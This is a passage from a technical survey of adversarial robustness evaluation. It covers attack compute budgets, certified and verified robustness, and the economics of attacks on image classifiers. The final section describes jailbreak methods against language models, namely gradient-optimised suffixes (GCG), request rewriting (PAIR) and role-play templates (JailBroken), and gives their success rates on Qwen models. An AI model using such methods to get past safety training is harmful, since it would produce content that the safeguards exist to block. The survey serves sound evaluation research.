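Extra compute helped little against another defense, which trains a network with the Max-Mahalanobis center loss to pull its output toward a fixed target point for each class. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% accuracy after one run and 85.58% after five restarts, well above the 31.4% reported in the defense's paper. Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to under 0.5% by attacking the distance between the output and the target points, which the defense uses to choose a label. Croce and Hein reduced it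 to 0.53% using PGD with the margin loss, which they had not designed for this defense. Changing the loss can therefore count as adaptation in one paper and as an off-the-shelf improvement in another.

The table lists the cases in which the number of gradient steps is known before and after the change:

| Defense | Change to the attack | Gradient steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble diversity | Step size tripled | 10, unchanged | 48% to 26% |
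| Ensemble diversity | Longer run | 10 to 250 | 26% to 10% |
| Ensemble diversity | Three repetitions | 250 to 750 | 10% to 7% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | Cross-entropy to DLR | 500, unchanged | 67.77% to 36.58% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | Restarts with cross-entropy | 100 to 500 | 89.48% to 85.58% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | Cross-entropy to margin loss | 500, unchanged | 85.72% to 0.53% |

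Adapting an attack to a defense can itself take a lot of compute. The k-winners-take-all defense keeps only the *k* largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations survive, so the model's scores jump and the gradient at one point is of little use for predicting the scores nearby. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by estimating each gradient from 20,000 slightly altered copies of the image. With 100 such steps, they reduced accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16%, using about two million forward passes per image.

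Mixup inference also needed a redesigned attack. It blends each input with other images at random and averages the model's predictions. The original evaluation averaged the images produced by several ordinary attacks, which ignores the blending. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged gradients over random blends at every step, and accuracy fell from 57% to 43.9%. Adversarial training without mixup inference reached 42.5%, so the defense added very little.

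### "The attacker merely spent more"

A defender may object that accuracy fell only because the attacker used more compute. Anyone can check this by running the better attack at the defender's original compute budget. For ensemble diversity, ten steps of a more sensible size are enough to refute the reported 48%, even if the claim is limited to attacks using 20 passes. These results would not refute a claim of 20% at 20 passes, because Tramèr and colleagues needed longer runs to get below 26%.

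The objection is weak as a general reply to AutoAttack. Croce and Hein say that AutoAttack uses about as much compute as the original evaluations did on average, and most of the large drops in robust accuracy came from models on which cross-entropy attacks failed and attacks with other losses succeeded. Using the same compute with a better loss would have revealed much of the problem in the original evaluations.

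The objection is stronger for k-winners-take-all, but only against the lowest accuracy figures. AutoAttack, with at most 9,700 passes, reduced one such model's accuracy from a reported 52.4% to 18.50%. Square Attack with twenty times its usual budget left 8.0% accuracy on 500 images. The attack that reduced accuracy to almost zero took millions of passes. A defender could still claim some accuracy at 10,000 passes, but not the 52.4% in the paper. A defender can't use the objection to support a worst-case claim, because all these attacks stayed within the perturbation bound.

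The defender also can't exclude adaptation as an unfair advantage, since all 13 defenses claimed white-box robustness. Using knowledge of the defense to choose a loss takes a researcher's time but may add no passes. If averaging gradients adds passes to each step, the evaluator should count them.

### Spending a fixed budget on several attacks

AutoAttack doesn't let users trade accuracy against compute. *Adversarial Frontiers* treats the choice of attacks as an allocation problem. It starts with a pool of gradient-based attacks that search for the smallest adversarial change, each limited to 1,000 forward and backward passes. A greedy algorithm then builds an ensemble by repeatedly making the addition that improves the result most per extra pass. It stops at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes, and each larger ensemble extends the smaller one.

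To measure quality, the method records the smallest successful perturbation that any attack in the pool found for each image. This gives a curve of accuracy against perturbation size, called the "attack frontier", which no ensemble drawn from the pool can beat. An ensemble scores 100% if it matches the frontier at every size. The algorithm chose its ensembles on 17 models, and the paper tested them on 13 others.

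On those 13 models, increasing the budget from 4,000 to 12,000 passes raised the average L-infinity score from 99.29% to 99.57%. The average score for L1, a norm that adds up the sizes of all the changes, rose more, from 97.83% to 98.94%. The 12,000-pass ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack's score on all 13 models in L1, 12 in L2 and 10 in L-infinity.

The new ensembles compare less well at the single L-infinity bound that leaderboards use, where AutoAttack left accuracy 0.2 points lower on average than even the 12,000-pass ensembles did. On one ImageNet model, AutoAttack left 32.2% accuracy with an average of 3,244 passes, while the new ensemble left 33.1% with 12,000. The result was reversed on one CIFAR-10 model in L2, where the new ensemble left 63.5% with 4,000 passes and AutoAttack left 64.6% with 6,377. The number of passes is therefore a poor guide to the strength of ensembles that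 contain different attacks. AutoAttack has the advantage of being designed for one bound, whereas the new ensembles have to cover the whole curve.

A score near 100% also means only that the ensemble comes close to the best result of the attacks in its pool. The pool contains no black-box attacks, and *Adversarial Frontiers* acknowledges that it doesn't faithfully evaluate defenses that hide their gradients. Every attack in the pool might do badly against a defense like k-winners-take-all, so an ensemble could match the pool's best result and still miss most of the adversarial examples.

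The nested budgets still save work when comparing two models. If a new defense has lower accuracy under the 4,000-pass ensemble than an established one has under the 12,000-pass ensemble, it would also rank lower at 12,000 passes, because the extra passes can't raise its accuracy. This doesn't prove that the established defense has higher worst-case accuracy, because a stronger attack might lower its accuracy too.

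### Rankings that change with the budget

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) proposed plotting accuracy against the number of attack iterations or queries, much as later work on language models plots success against arithmetic operations. The paper tested 16 defended and undefended models and found that the ranking of two defenses under the same attack could change with the number of iterations.

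Dong and colleagues read such a curve differently from Athalye and colleagues, who did not count a slower search as greater robustness. In their example, one defense falls to zero accuracy after 10 iterations and another after 100. They call the second more "resistant" to the attack, while noting that both have a worst-case accuracy of zero. This use of the word is sensible as long as the attack is named. The step-size result for ensemble diversity showed that better settings can remove much of a defense's resistance without extra compute.

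Huang and colleagues measured how much short attacks mislead someone choosing among many models. Of their 42 pretrained networks, 17 lost at least 20 percentage points of accuracy when the attack changed from PGD-10×5 to PGD-200×5. A network's accuracy under the short attack was almost useless for predicting the size of this drop, with a rank correlation of −0.006. In a follow-up on five networks, 500 steps broke 27.9% of one group of images that had survived 200 steps.

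They found a better predictor in the records of the short attack. For each image, they calculated how much one large step would reduce the gap between the correct class and its nearest rival if the network were linear. They defined "drift" as the extra reduction the ten-step attack achieved over a one-step attack, divided by that prediction. Median drift had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the later loss of accuracy, and 0.882 on 11 held-out networks.

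Suppose an evaluator has enough compute to run the long attack on only 11 of the 42 networks. The 11 with the highest drift are all among the 17 fragile networks, while the 11 with the highest accuracy under the short attack include five fragile ones. A random choice of 11 would include between four and five on average. The evaluator can therefore use drift to choose which networks to run the long attack on, but the final comparison still has to come from the long attack.

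These were mostly networks without adversarial training. Huang and colleagues also tested four robustly trained networks, and none lost any accuracy between the two budgets at the same small perturbation bound. *Adversarial Frontiers* ranks defended models by the area under their accuracy curves, and the ranking was the same at all three budgets in six of eight combinations of norm and dataset. The smallest of those budgets was 4,000 passes, so this doesn't show that a 20-pass test would have given the same ranking.

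### RobustBench and attacks beyond AutoAttack

RobustBench, the public leaderboard, ranks models using AutoAttack at one fixed bound for each norm, so the leading entries have all been tested with the same four attacks. Croce and colleagues, who run it, also invite outside evaluations with adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack flags that its figure may be too high, and they restrict entry to keep out defenses that only make gradient-based attacks ineffective. Entries do not have to be tested with an adaptive attack, but the result of a successful one replaces the AutoAttack figure.

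For a new defense outside those restrictions, AutoAttack may not be enough. Croce and Hein describe it as a minimal test. The standard version doesn't suit defenses that make random choices, so their version for those defenses averages 20 gradients at every Auto-PGD step. It also leaves out FAB, whose results lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can undo them. Defenses that reject suspicious images need a different attack, because AutoAttack only tries to change the label.

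A black-box attack that does better than the white-box ones is a warning sign, because white-box attacks have more information. On the k-winners-take-all model, the black-box Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%, while the best gradient-based component reduced it only to 32.34%. The sign isn't conclusive, since Square Attack was also usually the strongest component on MNIST, including on adversarially trained models whose figures fell by only a point or two.

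Tramèr and colleagues think that every new defense needs an attack designed by hand. AutoAttack had been tested on four of the 13 defenses they studied, and on two of those it only partly succeeded, while their own attacks succeeded completely. Like Carlini, they point out that someone can always block a fixed attack without making the model robust. The more widely researchers use one ensemble, the more likely they are to select, even unintentionally, defenses that happen to resist it. A large compute budget doesn't prevent this if the evaluator uses it to run the same four attacks in AutoAttack.

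## Certificates and exact verification as a check on finite attacks

However long an attack runs, its failure doesn't prove that an image has no adversarial examples. A certificate does, because it is a proof that no perturbation within the bound changes the model's label for that image. Certified accuracy, written *K* below, is the share of test images that have both a correct label and a certificate. It bounds worst-case accuracy from below, while an attack bounds it from above:

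$$K\le W\le M(a).$$

Suppose a model has 60% measured robust accuracy and 45% certified accuracy for the same perturbation bound and test images. The attack proves that the model fails on 40% of the images, and the certificates prove that it withstands every attack within that bound on 45%. A longer attack may break some of the undecided 15%, and a better proof method may certify others, but no amount of attack compute can push robust accuracy below 45%.

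An attack that stops too early makes a defense look more robust than it is. Stopping a proof attempt too early has the opposite effect, because the evaluator has to count the image as uncertified.

### The Lipschitz margin argument

One kind of certificate needs only a limit on how fast the model's scores can change. A function is *L*-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than *L* times the change in its input. Take a network in which every class score is 1-Lipschitz in the L2 norm, so that changing the image by a distance *d* moves each score by at most *d*. Suppose the score for "cat" is 5, the score for "dog" is 3, and all others are lower. To change the label to "dog", an attacker has to close a gap of 2. A change of length *d* can lower the cat score by at most *d* and raise the dog score by at most *d*, so it closes at most 2*d* of the gap. Any change shorter than 1 therefore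 leaves the label as it was. With a gap *g* between the top two scores and a constant *L* for each score, the label can't change if

$$\|\delta\|_2<\frac{g}{2L}.$$

Nothing in this argument depends on how the attacker searches, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

The designer can enforce the limit layer by layer. If no layer increases the distance between two inputs, the whole chain doesn't either. A ReLU, the common unit that replaces negative values with zero, has this property. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix and may stretch distances, so Qian and Wegman (2018), in *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks*, divide each matrix by an upper bound on how much it can stretch any input. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of these networks, certifying an image takes a single forward pass once the constant is known.

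For a certificate to be useful, training has to make the gap *g* large relative to the known constant *L*. Dividing all scores by a million divides both *L* and *g* by a million, so the certified distance stays the same. When Qian and Wegman left out their limit on the weights, the average gap on MNIST was 68.3, compared with 2.8 for their main model, yet an attack with 1,000 iterations reduced accuracy to 0%.

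### A million iterations on MNIST

Qian and Wegman also tested whether such a network would hold up better than adversarial training when the attacker gets far more iterations. They used an attack by Carlini and Wagner that looks for the smallest L2 change that alters the label, and counted a success if that change had a length of at most 3. The adversarially trained model was the public MNIST network by Mądry and colleagues. The table gives accuracy on MNIST by the maximum number of iterations:

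| Model | No attack | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.1% | 70.2% | 0.05% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 98.5% | 91.7% | 51.5% | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.6% |
| Lipschitz-bounded | 98.7% | 77.6% | 20.3% | 20.1% | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| Lipschitz-bounded, with adversarial training | 98.2% | 75.6% | 24.4% | 24.4% | 24.4% | 24.4% |

At 1,000 attack iterations, the adversarially trained model still looks more than twice as robust as either Lipschitz-bounded model, but at 10,000 it ranks below both. For example, after 1,000 iterations on one image of a zero, the smallest change the attack had found that made the adversarially trained model classify it as a five had a length of 4.4, which is over the limit. After 10,000 iterations, the attack had found one of length 2.1.

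On CIFAR-10, with an L2 limit of 1.5, the adversarially trained model's accuracy under attack fell from 13.9% at 100 iterations to 9.4% at 1,000 and 9.0% at 10,000. Ten runs of 1,000 iterations reduced it to 8.7%, slightly lower than the single run of 10,000. The Lipschitz-bounded model stayed at about 10%, or about 20% when adversarial training was added.

The comparison is unfavourable to adversarial training in that Mądry and colleagues had trained their networks against L-infinity changes, while the test used the L2 norm. Qian and Wegman chose these networks as the best available, citing a report that training against L2 attacks had given weaker L2 robustness, and they trained their own combined models against L-infinity changes too. The table is still poor evidence of what adversarial training can achieve in the norm it was designed for.

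Qian and Wegman call the slow decline an artifact of the attacker, because the MNIST model's gradients are near zero in parts of the input space that the attack needs many iterations to cross. They think a more advanced attack might reach 7.6% quickly. If so, the 51.5% at 1,000 iterations would not support even a robustness claim limited to that compute budget.

The flat rows are attack results, not certificates. Qian and Wegman attribute their models' stability to the guarantee, which rules out any successful change shorter than half the gap. On MNIST the average gap was 2.8, so the average guarantee covers a length of 1.4, but the attack was allowed 3, and a certificate at that limit would need a gap of 6. On CIFAR-10 the average gap was 0.34, and a certificate at the limit of 1.5 would need a gap of 3. The 20.1% is therefore a converged attack result that a different attack could still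 lower. The guarantee is probably pessimistic, since the smallest successful changes in their examples were much longer than the guaranteed minimum, but this evidence also comes from attacks.

### Deciding each image exactly

Exact verification tries to settle every image, by finding an adversarial example or proving that none exists. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, did this for networks built from linear layers and ReLUs. Such a network is linear as long as no ReLU switches between passing its input on and returning zero. The method gives each ReLU a variable *a* that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. For a unit whose input *z* can range from −2 to 3, the output *v* must satisfy

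$$v\ge 0,\quad v\ge z,\quad v\le 3a,\quad v\le z+2(1-a).$$

These constraints force *v* to be 0 when *a* = 0 and to equal *z* when *a* = 1. The solver then searches for an image within the perturbation bound for which some wrong class scores higher than the correct one.

There are too many on-off patterns to try each one, and the general problem is NP-hard, but two shortcuts make many cases manageable. Before the search, the method computes the range of inputs each unit can receive, and a unit that can't switch within the perturbation bound needs no variable. During the search, the solver lets the remaining variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easier and the attacker stronger. If this stronger attacker can't change the label, the solver can discard every pattern in that branch. On one MNIST network trained to be easy to certify, the solver settled more than 95% of images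 without branching.

Tjeng and colleagues compared the results with PGD. In the table, a range means that the solver reached its 20-minute time limit on some images. The MNIST bounds are fractions of the full grey scale, and "certified" training minimises a provable upper bound on the loss.

| Dataset and bound | Training | ReLUs | Accuracy under PGD | Worst-case accuracy | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
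| MNIST, 0.1 | Adversarial | 400 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 3.7 s |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Adversarial | 4,804 | 95.90% | 92.79–95.79% | 136 s |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Certified | 500 | 88.49% | 69.19–85.64% | 312 s |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Certified | 4,804 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 3.5 s |
| MNIST, 0.4 | Certified | 4,804 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 5.1 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Certified | 6,244 | 51.77% | 49.80–50.16% | 22 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Certified | 107,496 | 23.48% | 22.40–22.71% | 15 s |

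PGD's estimate was within about two points of the exact robust accuracy for most of these networks, but it was almost ten points too high for the MNIST network at a bound of 0.4. That network misclassified 26.13% of the unaltered images. Among the correctly classified images that had an adversarial example, PGD failed to find one for about 43%.

The misses were concentrated on images whose nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the permitted region. Tjeng and colleagues used one random start per image, so restarts might have found some of the missed examples, as they did on the logit pairing models. They also warn that someone could train a network to place its adversarial examples near the edge, so that it looks robust when tested with PGD but isn't.

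Heavier attacks also miss some adversarial examples. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight that a small network still classified correctly after PGD-200×10. Exhaustive search found a permitted change that made the network classify it as a "two".

The number of ReLUs is a poor guide to verification time. The network with 107,496 ReLUs took 15 seconds per image on average, while the one with 500 took 312 seconds. The number of ReLUs that can switch within the bound matters more. Two of the MNIST networks share an architecture with 4,804 ReLUs. On average, about 121 could switch in the network with certified training and 546 in the adversarially trained one, which took almost 40 times as long to verify.

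This makes exact verification least useful for adversarial training, where it is most needed. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, an adversarially trained network had 57.99% accuracy under PGD-200×10, but Gowal and colleagues could not prove any accuracy above zero with a solver limit of ten minutes per image. Their own method passes a range of values through each layer and trains the network to classify correctly even with the worst combination of final scores in the resulting ranges. Its accuracy under the same attack was lower, at 54.91%, but its verified accuracy was at least 50.02%. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), an exact solver with a one-hour limit ran out of time on adversarially and normally trained networks, even on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes.

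A better attack can also narrow the gap between measured accuracy and the proven bound. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) corrected PGD for problems such as a loss of zero, which leaves the attack without a usable gradient. On networks with certified training, the corrections lowered measured accuracy by 0.58 to 1.61 points, in one case to within 0.46 points of the bound.

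### What verification reached in 2025 and 2026

The best verifiers now run on GPUs. They replace each nonlinear unit with linear upper and lower limits, and split the problem into cases where those limits are too loose. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for six convolutional networks with recent certified training. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. The last column adds the undecided images to the certified ones, which gives the highest worst-case accuracy still possible:

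| Dataset and bound | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified | Undecided | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
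| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

In all three pairs the possible ranges overlap, so the verifier could not determine which network has the higher worst-case accuracy. At ε = 2/255 the wide CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower, but it could still be the more robust network. The 2,994 undecided cases alone would take about 830 hours of machine time at 1,000 seconds each.

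Other tasks in the competition use residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, and the bound is only 1/255. For the transformers, the organisers kept only images that a simple verifier had failed to certify and that PGD-100×1000 had failed to break with 100,000 gradient steps per image.

Lipschitz certificates scale much further because they need no search. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet and improved certified accuracy by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models at ε = 1.

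### The price of a proof

Models can often be certified only for small perturbation bounds. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), a Lipschitz network for CIFAR-10 had 81.6% accuracy on unaltered images. Its certified accuracy was 70.6% at an L2 bound of 36/255 and 42.5% at 108/255. The larger bound is about 0.42, still below the common test bound of 0.5.

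At larger bounds, certified networks are less accurate on ordinary images. The standard CIFAR-10 network certified at 8/255 classifies 57.19% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 87.3% for the adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues. The adversarially trained network also has 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the certified network has a certified accuracy of 35.49%. A new attack might lower the AutoAttack figure but cannot lower the certified one, so a user has to choose between higher measured accuracy and a guarantee.

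In return, stronger attacks may find almost no additional errors. The same 2025 paper reports a CIFAR-10 network trained with interval bounds that had 35.4% accuracy under attack and 35.3% certified accuracy at 8/255. Even ten thousand restarts could lower its measured accuracy by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

Randomized smoothing needs no special architecture, but its guarantee is probabilistic. Like the voting defense described earlier, it returns the most frequent label over many noisy samples, but it adds the noise to the image itself. If one label wins by a large enough margin, a small L2 change can't alter the result. The proof uses the exact margin, which the evaluator can only estimate from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate holds at a chosen confidence level. A larger sample can certify a larger distance. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers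 via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) counts randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the state of the art for L2 changes.

A wide gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can come from a loose certificate rather than a weak attack. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) attributes part of the gap for smoothed models to certificates that ignore how slowly the underlying network's output changes with its input. Accounting for this brought certified accuracy closer to accuracy under PGD, although the paper presents the adjusted figure as an approximation, not a guarantee.

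A certificate also applies only to the image checked. Even if a model has 66% certified accuracy on a test set, each new photograph a user submits needs its own proof. The proof takes one forward pass with a Lipschitz network, but an exact verifier may run for minutes and end without an answer. A successful proof shows only that the predicted label is stable, so the label may still be wrong.

Finally, the proof's validity depends on the software that produced it. Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples from eight of the 13 tools, including one from α,β-CROWN and 94 from the fourth-placed NeuralSAT. One of the competition's tests contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that PGD has difficulty finding, to catch verifiers that wrongly declare a network safe. Many verifiers also assume exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds at every step,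 so an image very close to the decision boundary can get a different label on different hardware.

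## Bounding the attacker by what an attack costs

Few networks come with proofs of robustness, so for most defenses researchers can claim only that attacks have failed so far. One response is to judge a defense by how much it costs to break rather than by its worst-case accuracy. Real attackers have limited money and time, so if an attack costs more than it earns, they will go elsewhere, even though adversarial examples still exist. On this view, researchers should report robustness per unit of cost.

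*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the normal logic of computer security. Any attacker with enough resources succeeds, so security mechanisms exist to raise the attacker's cost, either by requiring more resources or by making failure more costly. *Risk Under Pressure* compares this to the "work factor" in classical security, the computational effort needed to breach a system.

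Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) note in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that companies often deploy statistical malware detectors on the assumption that a motivated attacker can fool them. These detectors are still useful because they can catch known malware from unsophisticated attackers or help route malicious files to the right expert sooner.

The premises are plausible, but they support a limit of 20 gradient steps only if the twenty-first step costs the attacker something that matters.

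### What a gradient step costs

Suppose an attacker spends *T* gradient steps on an image at a price of *c* per step. The attack succeeds with probability *s*, and a success is worth *g*. Let *h* stand for other costs per use, such as labour or new accounts, and let *F* be the one-off cost of preparing the attack, spread over *N* uses. The attack pays if

$$s\,g > c\,T + h + \frac{F}{N}.$$

At the earlier rough rate of two million gradient steps per GPU-hour, and an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, a step costs one ten-thousandth of a cent:

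| Attack | GPU time per image | Cost per image | Cost for a million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 0.04 seconds | $0.00002 | $20 |
| PGD-1000 | 1.8 seconds | $0.001 | $1,000 |
| PGD-1000×10 | 18 seconds | $0.01 | $10,000 |
| PGD-200×10,000 | 1 hour | $2 | $2 million |

Going from 20 steps to 1,000 adds about a tenth of a cent per image. If there are no other costs, the increase deters only attackers who would earn between 0.002 and 0.1 cents from a misclassified image. Even if the price were 100 times higher, 1,000 steps would cost ten cents. Price becomes a real deterrent only when an attacker runs the heaviest attack on many images.

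Compute also tends to get cheaper. If its price halved every two years, the same money would buy 32 times as many steps after ten years. This matters little for a classifier replaced every year, but more for one built into a car.

Better methods can lower the cost of an attack faster than cheaper hardware does. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) studies attacks that use only the model's predicted label. The first of these, the Boundary Attack, needed over 100,000 queries to find small perturbations reliably. Later attacks cut that number by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

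An attacker who can use the same image many times pays for the search only once. For example, someone who wants to post one banned picture from 1,000 accounts could run PGD-200×10,000 on it for $2, or 0.2 cents per post, provided the platform doesn't block copies. Adversarial examples also often transfer, so that an image made to fool one model fools another. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to test for this with a substitute model as similar to the defended one as possible. An attacker can also run the search on a substitute model and spread its cost over several targets.

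For many attackers, compute is a small part of the cost. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who wrote that "the optimization for an adversarial ex. is not the expensive part". He considered the engineering more expensive, because the attacker has to build a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature. This engineering cost makes *F* large in the inequality, and a limit on *T* doesn't change *F*.

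### Attackers who take a cheaper route

Someone weighing the effort an attack takes will also compare PGD with methods that need no gradients. Gilmer and colleagues discuss the common example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to fool a self-driving car. This takes effort and expertise and may not work on the deployed system, whereas simply knocking the sign over always works. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or re-film a television screen, because their viewers will accept the altered picture. Spammers design images from scratch to get past filters.

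Making PGD more expensive helps a defense only until PGD costs more than the cheapest other attack. If cropping a video evades a filter for one cent, raising the cost of PGD from one cent to $100 doesn't raise the attacker's cost, because they can still crop the video.

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for gradient-based attacks in practice. In their slides, they report finding no incidents caused by adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which gave uncertain results for about 9,000 webpages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found tricks known for decades.

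This is weak evidence that gradient attacks don't happen. The sample contained pages near the detector's decision boundary, but PGD raises the loss as far as it can, so it may produce images that the model misclassifies with confidence. A list of uncertain cases would not include them. Apruzzese and colleagues concede on their poster that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

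Some systems give attackers little access to gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders normally can't see the gradients of a network intrusion detector or query it at will, and considers blind changes to the traffic more practical. But an attacker without gradients may still use a lot of compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, using more forward passes in place of each gradient computation.

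If real attackers don't compute gradients, a 20-step white-box attack is as unrealistic as a 1,000-step one, so realism doesn't justify testing with fewer steps. The perturbation bound is also hard to defend as realistic, because Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need an indistinguishable change and found no compelling case. A defender who limits compute for the sake of realism but keeps ε = 8/255 applies that standard only where it helps the defense.

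Carlini and colleagues accept that norm bounds don't match real threats well. They defend the bounds because they are precise enough for principled work, and because a model that fails within them will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models too. That is a good reason to keep ε, but it justifies the bound as part of a measurement, without reference to the attacker's finances.

### Limits that someone enforces

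A defender can enforce a query limit when the attacker can't copy the model, for example by logging each query, slowing the user down or closing the account. A phone with face recognition can also enforce a limit, even when a thief is holding it, by locking after a few failed attempts.

Queries can differ greatly in cost, as Debenedetti and colleagues show for filters that look for malware or banned images. An upload that the filter accepts costs the user almost nothing. One that it flags may cost them their account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore define the cost of an attack as

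$$Q_{\mathrm{total}}\,c_0+Q_{\mathrm{flagged}}\,c_{\mathrm{flagged}},$$

where *Q*<sub>total</sub> counts all queries, *Q*<sub>flagged</sub> counts those that the filter flags, *c*<sub>0</sub> is the small price of any query, and *c*<sub>flagged</sub> is the much larger extra price of a flagged one.

They tested existing attacks on an ImageNet classifier and treated each image's original label as the one a filter would flag. To reach a median L-infinity distance of 8/255, HopSkipJump took a median of 3,591 queries, 1,789 of them flagged. RayS took 328, with 244 flagged. If every flagged query costs the attacker an account worth ten cents and the rest are free, HopSkipJump costs $178.90 and RayS $24.40. Even RayS then costs more than 20,000 times as much as PGD-1000 in the table above.

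Attackers can have fewer queries flagged by making more queries in total. These attacks often search along a line for the point where the label changes. A binary search over 1,000 positions takes about ten queries, and the filter flags about half of them. Moving one position at a time from the harmless end may take up to 1,000 queries, but the filter flags only the last.

Using this idea, Debenedetti and colleagues reduced the flagged queries of RayS by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5, while its other queries rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.4. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, the modified attack made 2.2 times fewer flagged queries than the original. Their stealthiest L2 attack made 1.5 to 1.8 times fewer flagged queries but 350 to 1,400 times as many others, so it makes sense only if a flagged query costs roughly 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one. They recommend reporting both counts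 so that readers can apply their own costs.

An attacker can get around an enforced per-account query limit by buying more accounts, so the limit effectively sets a price per query. A query limit also doesn't restrict offline compute. Someone with 100 queries can run millions of passes on a substitute model between one query and the next, and a black-box claim with a query limit should cover attackers who do this.

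Contest organisers can enforce limits too. The NIPS 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defenses limited running time, and the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge capped queries. Such rules make entries comparable and keep the contest affordable, but attackers outside the contest don't have to follow them.

The choice of unit also affects who wins. In the 2021 MLSEC contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. Apruzzese and colleagues note that the winning team used 320 queries but was the last of the top teams to submit. The third-place team used 608 and submitted first. An attacker in a hurry might prefer the third-place result, and both teams relied on their own expertise, which a query count doesn't measure. Apruzzese and colleagues also surveyed 88 research papers on attacks and defenses. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and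 none included human effort.

A deadline can limit compute without any action by the defender. Gilmer and colleagues mention that computation becomes relevant when the attacker and defender act in real time. If an attacker has to alter live video at 30 frames per second, one GPU at the rate used above can run about 18 gradient steps per frame, slightly fewer than PGD-20 needs. This may be one of the few settings where an attacker has time for about 20 steps but not 1,000. But successive frames look alike, so the attacker can start each search from the last frame's perturbation and accumulate more than 5,000 steps in ten seconds. To rely on the deadline, the defender would have to show that carrying perturbations over doesn't help.

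### Plotting risk against compute

An evaluator can report results for a range of budgets when nobody enforces a limit. *Risk Under Pressure* does this for ten language models and three attacks that try to make a model answer harmful requests. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) adds a short string to the request and uses gradients to improve it, testing 128 candidate changes at each step. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request, and JailBroken applies ready-made templates such as role-play.

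The paper estimates a forward pass at 2*NL* floating-point operations, for a model with *N* parameters and a text of *L* tokens, and a backward pass at twice that. For each number of steps λ, it calculates the risk *R*(λ), which is the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded, and the average compute per request so far, *C*(λ). Plotting *R* against *C* gives a risk-compute curve. The compute to a threshold τ is

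$$C_{@\tau}=\min_{\lambda}\{\,C(\lambda): R(\lambda)\ge\tau\,\}.$$

The table gives this figure in trillions of operations (TFLOPs) for τ = 50%, along with the success rate after ten steps. SafeRL is a version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training.

| Model | GCG, compute to 50% | GCG, success | JailBroken, compute to 50% | JailBroken, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
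| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached | 36% | 21.2 | 86% |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 189.0 | 67% | 24.5 | 83% |

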